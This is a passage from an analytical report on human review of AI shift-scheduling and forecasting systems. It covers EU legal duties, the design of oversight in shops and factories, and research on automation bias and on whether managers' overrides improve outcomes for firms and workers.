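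The division works badly where workers have no representatives. Most small shops have neither a works council nor an active union, and an inspector is unlikely to visit over one missing Friday shift. The European Parliament's plan would help by letting workers themselves request a review of a whole system. That seems a better solution than interpreting Article 22 so broadly that every business decision counts as a decision about someone.

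### What the employer needs at each step

To be safe, an employer can design its oversight around the strictest rule that might apply at each step. The design below assumes that the scheduler is a high-risk AI system, that the AI Act's duties are in effect, and that a works council or union exists. It also meets the AI suppliers' requirements for human review of shifts.

| Step and strictest likely rule | Who reviews | What they see | What they can change | What the employer records |
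|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast:** AI Act, if part of the scheduler | An operations manager, each week | Predicted and actual sales, with known local events | The forecast for any hour | Both figures, each correction and the reason |
| **Staffing level:** safety and consultation duties, or an agreed limit | A regional manager, with workers' representatives | Pace, queues, missed breaks, injuries and total hours lost | The target and the minimum number of cashiers | The old and new target, the consultation and the reasons |
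| **Ranking and assignment:** Article 22 and the AI Act | The shop manager before publication; another manager after a complaint | The facts behind each score, who got no shift, and each worker's usual hours | The score, the shift and the use of reserve hours | The original proposal, the evidence, the final result and the reviewer |
| **Same-day cancellation:** the rules for assignment, plus those on late changes | The duty manager | Current demand, volunteers, recent cancellations and any compensation due | Whether to cancel, and whose shift | The time, the reason, the person chosen and the notice given |
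| **Production schedule:** codetermination of working hours | The planner, then the works council for any extra shift | Alternative dates, crew needed, rest periods and previous weekends worked | The date, the size of the run and the conditions for Saturday work | The alternatives, their costs and the agreement reached |

The ranking needs the most work. The shop manager has to examine twelve workers' weeks, which takes 24 minutes at two minutes each. If she publishes the rota at noon on Wednesday, workers could have until noon on Thursday to object. Another manager could answer by 18:00, early enough for a worker whose objection succeeds to get her Friday shift.

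She can get it only if the employer has hours to give her. If each of the twelve usually works 20 hours a week, the shop schedules 240 hours, and a 2% reserve is 4.8 hours. Rounding that up to five would let the reviewer restore one five-hour shift a week without taking it from a colleague. If several workers win in the same week, the employer needs more hours or a rule agreed in advance for choosing between them.

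The reviewer should also be able to remove absences from the score that ought not to count. After the Deliveroo ruling, an employer that already does this for technical faults will find it hard to explain why it can't do the same for strikes, illness or caring for a sick child. The software would need health data to recognise sick leave, which creates a privacy problem. One solution is for the payroll office to mark an absence as "do not count" without passing on the reason, so that the shop manager sees only the mark.

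The records have to include decisions in which nobody intervened. Foodinho's expert sampled only deactivations linked to staff email addresses in a particular format, so he left out any that the system might have carried out by itself. A supermarket could make the same mistake by counting only the shifts that managers edited. Its log should include every assignment, with a field that is left empty if no person considered the assignment.

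Average review times can also hide rushed reviews. In the same case, an expert report found that staff validated new riders' documents at a manageable average rate, but Garante Privacy pointed to peaks when they would have had to work much faster. A manager who usually spends two minutes per worker may spend five seconds in the week before Christmas, when the rota changes most. The employer should therefore check the shortest reviews as well as the average, and add a second reviewer in busy weeks.

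For the same-day cancellation, there may be no time to involve a second manager. The shop can agree beforehand on how to choose who loses the shift, starting with people who would like to go home. If nobody volunteers, the duty manager decides, and the screen should show her who has already lost a shift that month. She should also be able to keep all eight cashiers even if the evening will be quiet, but she isn't really free to do so if her bonus depends on cancelling the shift.

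The factory's planner needs a similar choice before the sales department confirms a delivery date. Once the plant has promised the customer delivery on Monday, refusing the Saturday run may mean breaking a contract. The software should therefore show the planner beforehand how many workers the run needs and the weekends they have already worked. The works council can agree in advance to, say, four Saturday runs a quarter, staffed by volunteers first, so that the planner has to ask again only for a fifth run.

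## Evidence on whether human review improves decisions

Checking twelve workers' weeks takes the shop manager 24 minutes, and that time is well spent only if the rota gets better. The usual case for human review rests on three premises:

1. Reviewers notice the software's errors.
2. They are free to act on what they notice.
3. Their changes improve the result.

When the software is good, sound decisions far outnumber faulty ones, so a reviewer can easily do more harm than good. Suppose 30 of the supermarket's 300 shift assignments are wrong. If the manager fixes half of them, she removes 15 errors. If she also spoils 6% of the 270 sound assignments, she adds about 16, and the rota ends up slightly worse. In general, a review reduces the number of errors only if

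$$e\,d > (1-e)\,f$$

Here $e$ is again the share of assignments that are wrong, $d$ is the share of those the manager corrects, and $f$ is the share of sound assignments she spoils. For her review to reduce errors when the error rate is 10%, she must be more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong assignment as to spoil a sound one. At an error rate of 1%, the threshold rises to 99 times. A manager who improves the output of mediocre software can therefore make the output of better software worse.

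### Whether reviewers notice errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require such oversight and concluded that, on the available evidence, people can't do what the policies expect of them.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, though its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. A manager who accepts a faulty attendance score makes an error of commission, because she follows wrong advice. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a worker's six months without a Friday shift because the software didn't flag it.

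*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 2,784 people in the United States caught wrong suggestions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure presented as an AI's, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures by hand and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work.

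The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggested figure. Accepting every suggestion would have given the right answer 43% of the time, but participants were right about two-thirds of the time. Review therefore helped a great deal, though the suggestions were wrong far more often than an employer would tolerate from an AI scheduler.

Participants caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that had to be spotted by applying the definitions in the instructions. In one table, 79% of participants rejected a correct figure because recognising it as correct took specialist knowledge of how companies account for purchased electricity. A shop manager will probably notice a shift given to someone on holiday. She is more likely to miss a score that counts legally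 protected leave, and she may "correct" an assignment that is right for a reason she doesn't know.

The researchers had surveyed 1,230 of the participants about AI a week earlier. Those sceptical of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. Scepticism helped when four in seven suggestions were wrong, but it could reduce accuracy with software that is usually right. Seeing three wrong figures at the start did not make participants better at catching errors later.

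Online participants have little at stake and often know nothing about the subject, so these results may be too pessimistic about managers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four that didn't, experts did tasks that matched their work. The evidence of bias was much weaker in the studies that found it among experts doing realistic tasks.

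Expertise does not fully protect reviewers from being misled by an AI. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and the experienced ones were also susceptible.

### Whether reviewers are free to act

A small amount of extra work can discourage corrections. In half of the groups in the greenhouse gas experiment, anyone who rejected a figure had to enter the right one. These participants let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. A scheduling program that requires a manager to find a replacement before removing anyone would probably deter both good and bad changes.

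Garcia and colleagues studied hotel managers who received price recommendations from an algorithm and could keep the old price with almost no effort. According to the summary in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the managers knew useful things that the algorithm didn't, but they changed prices too rarely and lost revenue. The researchers concluded that letting the algorithm set prices on its own would have substantially improved results.

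Incentives can lead reviewers to make decisions worse. At one large retailer, managers could override a model that recommended what to stock. According to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, they lowered the model's recommendation in 37% of their overrides for independently owned stores, whose owners preferred to stock less, but in only 7% of their overrides for company stores. Overrides for the independent stores made decisions worse, often because a store went without a product that would probably have sold. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which appears to describe the same research, adds that overrides improved forecasts when the model had little past data or conditions were uncertain.

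A tight labour budget could influence a shop manager in the same way. Her employer can check for this by recording whether each change she makes to the schedule adds or cuts hours. If nearly all of them cut hours, pressure from head office is a likely explanation, since ordinary forecasting errors should sometimes require her to add hours.

Bonuses for accuracy have had mixed effects. Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of participants and found no meaningful improvement. In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues, also summarised in the special issue, people estimated Airbnb prices with an algorithm's advice. Financial incentives made them try harder and rely more on the advice, without reducing their performance. Paying managers for accuracy may therefore make them rely more on the software, even if their employer wants them to question it more.

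The EDPS notes that reviewers may fear the consequences of an override and may also feel unqualified to question a system that handles complex data. But *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which less skilled workers may override good advice to protect their reputation, because following it would reflect badly on their ability. A shop that praises managers for "using their judgment" could therefore get more overrides without getting better ones.

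Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with little time anchored more strongly on an AI's suggestion. In their own experiment, the time participants took was almost uncorrelated with accuracy before they controlled for other factors. After those controls, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but also rejected more correct figures. Participants took an average of 48 seconds for each of the last seven tables, twelve times as long as the supermarket manager has for each shift.

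Decisions made elsewhere in the company can limit a manager's choices before she writes the rota. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules*, a Gap manager recalls getting four days' notice of a visit from corporate leadership. Late changes to deliveries and unexpected sales also disrupted schedules.

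Some managers bypass the software. The Shopifreaks newsletter item *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, which retells another outlet's reporting, describes managers who complained that a staffing tool recommended cuts after brief dips in package volume. Amazon reportedly planned to enforce the tool's use more strictly. If the account is accurate, stricter enforcement would prevent the managers' mistakes but also stop them from using what they see on the warehouse floor.

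### Whether their changes improve the result

The clearest evidence on the third premise comes from a US car parts retailer. Its software recommended removing slow-selling products from stores, and its merchants, who choose what the stores stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, the retailer followed the merchants' decisions in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The trial covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

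For new products, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The software had no sales history for these products because dealers supply a car's parts while it is under warranty. The merchants could ask manufacturers, who already supplied the dealers, which parts were selling. The overrides lost money overall because most of the products were mature or in decline, and for those the software had better information than the merchants.

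A newer experiment in the same industry had the opposite overall result. Kesavan and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants adjust the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, which calculated how much to stock. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than with full automation. The gains were greatest for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers.

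One plausible explanation is that people do better when they correct the software's inputs than when they override its output. In the shop, the manager could enter Friday's street closure for roadworks and let the program recalculate, instead of deleting a cashier from the finished rota. But the two experiments concerned different decisions and did not test this explanation directly. The merchants may also have learned from the first trial, or the software may have changed.

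In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm told packers which items to put in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages and that this increased packing time. Packers sometimes departed from the instructions because they had a better solution than the algorithm, and sometimes because they disliked complicated instructions.

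Sun and colleagues then changed the algorithm to anticipate these departures, and randomly assigned orders to the new or the old version. Among the packages that workers were most likely to repack, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Designers can therefore learn from overrides, even mistaken ones, which instructions people find hard to follow.

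The study closest to the shop manager's situation is by Kwon, Raman and Tamayo. In *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, Kwon (2024) says it examines how managers can increase a store's labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules labour. This supports the idea that some overrides help, but it doesn't establish that the average one does. The study was still a working paper in 2026, according to the references of *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*.

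The experiment at Gap tested better scheduling rules, not overrides of individual shifts. From November 2015 to August 2016, 19 of 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago tried steadier schedules. Managers kept start and end times fixed, gave staff the same shifts from week to week, and offered a core group of part-timers more reliable hours. Employees could swap shifts through an app, and stores that seemed understaffed got a slightly larger labour budget.

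*New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, reports a 5.1% gain in productivity, from 3.3% more sales and 1.8% less labour. Workers made more effort and were late less often. Scheduling software that counts only wages would miss this benefit, because a rota that fits the forecast exactly can still cost more if people don't arrive on time. In another part of his thesis, Kwon also argues that inconsistent schedules can increase lateness and absence.

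The result doesn't measure the value of advance notice. Before the trial, Gap had introduced two weeks' notice and ended on-call shifts in all its US stores, UNC Kenan-Flagler notes, so the comparison stores had both. The overall figure also doesn't show which of the changes mattered most. Later evidence suggests the answer varies by store. Apaolaza, Gallino and Kwon analysed 280 million shifts worked by 1.3 million people at 20 US retail chains and found that different aspects of scheduling affected each store differently, according to an article published by the American Association for Physician Leadership.

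Evidence from outside retail is also mixed. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. Loan evaluators did better in a field experiment by Wang and colleagues, another study in the special issue. The evaluators and the algorithm together outperformed either alone in all four conditions, especially when the evaluators took contradictions in the algorithm's output as a sign that it was wrong.

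Some of the older results may no longer hold. Forecasting tools that draw on more data could reduce a merchant's or manager's advantage, though a shop manager will still learn some things before they show up in the data, such as a dispute between two cashiers. People's behaviour also changes with the technology. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that managers react more strongly to poor forecasts from AI than from traditional models, but adjust forecasts less as the algorithm improves.

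### Better for the firm or fairer to workers

Most field results for retail and warehouses measure what the firm gained, and the headline figures provide little information about how the changes affected workers' hours and pay.

| Experiment | Effect on the firm | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Car parts:** merchants veto the removal of products | Profitability 5.77% lower | Any effect on store staff |
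| **Car parts:** merchants adjust forecasts | Profit 4.92% higher | Any effect on store staff |
| **Alibaba:** software anticipates packers' departures | Packing time 4.5% lower for targeted packages | Whether packers then faced higher targets |
| **Gap:** steadier schedules | Productivity 5.1% higher | Whether the 1.8% saving in labour reduced anyone's pay |

Suppose a shop manager finds that the score of the cashier ranked eighth counted approved leave against her, and gives her the Friday shift that would have gone to the cashier ranked seventh. If both cashiers earn the same wage and work equally fast, neither sales nor labour costs change. A study of productivity would show no benefit from the correction, although it was clearly right.

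A manager might override a schedule to give every busy Friday shift to the same three fast cashiers. Sales per hour would rise, and a study of productivity would record an improvement, even though slower colleagues lost a shift every week. Evidence that overrides raise productivity therefore doesn't show that they make schedules fairer. Nor does lower productivity prove that the overrides were wrong, since a manager may knowingly accept slightly lower sales to spare someone a fourth Friday without work.

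People are not always fairer than software. *Introduction to the Special Issue* cites field research by Bai and colleagues, in which order pickers at an Alibaba warehouse thought an algorithm assigned work more fairly than a person did. It also summarises a study by Hu and colleagues of a lending platform whose human evaluators favoured women. In simulations, removing the evaluators' bias improved fairness and profits. A shop manager can have favourites too, and workers who suspect this may prefer a published rule to her discretion.

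Perceived fairness is only part of the question, because workers may approve of a procedure that regularly gives them too few hours. In a field experiment by Yang and colleagues, also in the special issue, involving a human adviser did not improve the quality of an AI's investment advice, but made customers trust it more and follow it more often. This benefited customers because the advice was good. In a workplace, the same trust could lead people to accept a poor rota because a manager approved it.

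### Whether weak review is worse than none

Green's second criticism is that ineffective oversight can do harm. If officials believe someone will catch the errors, they may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected. When it goes wrong, they and the vendor can blame the reviewer. He therefore proposes that public agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to examine and approve that justification before the agency starts using the system.

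In *Should we ban automated decisions?*, Adams-Prassl (2025) raises similar doubts about Article 22 of the GDPR. He argues that human intervention can be counterproductive and that a single rule for credit, health care, public services and employment cannot work well. He would ban automation only for specific decisions, such as dismissal. For others, people could help shape the system beforehand, challenge individual decisions afterwards, or regularly review the system's overall effects.

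One of three possible replies from defenders of human review is that laboratory results understate what experienced staff can do. The car parts experiment with forecast inputs supports this, because people working with the software beat full automation. But the judges and the hotel managers were experienced too, so experience alone doesn't determine whether human review helps.

Another argument for human review is that it has value beyond accuracy. A worker can explain to a reviewer why she missed a shift, and the reviewer has to answer her. This is a good reason to require a human decision on a dismissal, even if software would make slightly fewer mistakes, but it doesn't justify telling workers that a four-second check protects them from errors.

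A shop with twelve workers can't run a scientific trial before it buys a rota program, which is the most practical objection to Green's demand for evidence. But the vendor could test the review screen with managers from several shops, and each shop could occasionally plant a few errors, as described earlier. Green's demand seems reasonable if checks like these can satisfy it. An employer that has never checked whether its managers catch mistakes should not count their review as a safeguard.

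### Changes to review that researchers have tested

Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they make up their own minds before seeing it. The manager could note whom she would choose for a shift, then compare her choice with the software's ranking. This takes longer, so it suits a few contested Friday shifts better than all 300 assignments.

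Explanations can make over-reliance on AI worse, but in the same body of research they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. A reviewer can easily check the software's answer against a list of absence dates, but not against a paragraph about how the software weighs reliability.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment with parole decisions, states a more hopeful result in its title. The experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. That measure has the same weakness as an override rate, because agreeing with correct advice isn't bias.

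Balakrishnan and colleagues, whose experiments appear in the special issue, found that people tend to mix their own forecast with the algorithm's in a fixed proportion, whether or not they have information it lacks. Suppose the software predicts 480 transactions and the manager expects 400. If she always settles on 440, she moves too far from 480 when she has only a hunch, and not far enough when she knows the street will be closed. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced this mistake. Scheduling software could do the same by displaying a line such as "uses past sales, weather and promotions".

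In an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, the share of managers who left decisions to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50% when they learned how well they had performed at hiring. Shop managers might likewise become more selective about changing the forecast if they could see how their past changes had turned out.

Another approach is for people to review only the uncertain cases. A theoretical model and simulations by Fügener and colleagues support spending the time that automation frees on the hardest tasks, and the loan experiment suggests that contradictions are a good sign of which cases to review. For a rota, the software could flag a worker whom it ranks as reliable one week and unreliable the next. But the manager would miss cases where the software is wrong with high confidence, unless she also checked a small random sample of unflagged assignments.

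The closest evidence on requiring managers to record their reasons is indirect. It comes from a task in which reviewers who disagreed with a greenhouse gas figure had to enter the correct one. That isn't the same as explaining a decision, but both make disagreeing more work. A form that requires a reason only for overrides would therefore probably discourage them. Asking for an equally short reason when the manager accepts a flagged assignment would remove the difference in effort, but it would also take time from the review itself.

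*Introduction to the Special Issue*, citing work by Lian and colleagues, describes how San Francisco's school district redesigned its start times with an interactive tool. Officials could explore thousands of nearly optimal timetables instead of accepting or rejecting one, and the new timetable saved $5 million a year. This was a single implementation without a comparison group, but the approach seems promising for rotas, where many assignments cost exactly the same and the manager could choose the one that spreads Friday shifts most evenly.

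Employers may also be tempted to have a second AI do the checking. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether language models that look for security flaws in software rely too much on another tool's assurances. An AI reviewer therefore needs to be tested for overreliance, just as a human reviewer does.

### What remains unmeasured

The field studies concern people who change a recommendation before or while the firm acts on it. They provide little evidence about review after a complaint, which could work better because the worker often already knows about the error. But this kind of review depends on workers learning of the decision and daring to object. A useful study would compare contested decisions with a random sample of uncontested ones to find out how many errors never reach a reviewer.

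There is also little direct evidence on the outcomes that matter most to workers. A good trial comparing reviewed and unreviewed rotas would record each person's hours and pay, how evenly unpopular shifts were shared, and how many wrong scores went uncorrected, as well as sales. It would have to run for months, because one lost shift may be due to chance and the benefits of steadier work take time to appear. The OECD's consultation experiment included job quality, but only in a simulation.

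Staffing levels are even harder to study. If head office lowers a staffing target and queues grow, managers can measure the lost sales fairly quickly. Exhaustion, injuries and resignations may take a year to show up and can have many other causes. A firm that judges a reviewer's changes after a month will therefore tend to undervalue those that protect workers.

Even firms with plenty of data may never learn whether a particular override was right. If the manager adds an eighth cashier and the queues stay short, she can't tell whether seven would have been enough. De Véricourt and Gurkan, also in the special issue, show in a theoretical model that such uncertainty can leave decision-makers permanently unsure whether the machine is better than they are. The car parts retailer avoided this problem by ignoring its merchants' vetoes in randomly chosen stores. A shop could likewise ignore some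 changes to its sales forecast at random, but it could hardly justify leaving a worker's wrong attendance record uncorrected for the sake of an experiment.
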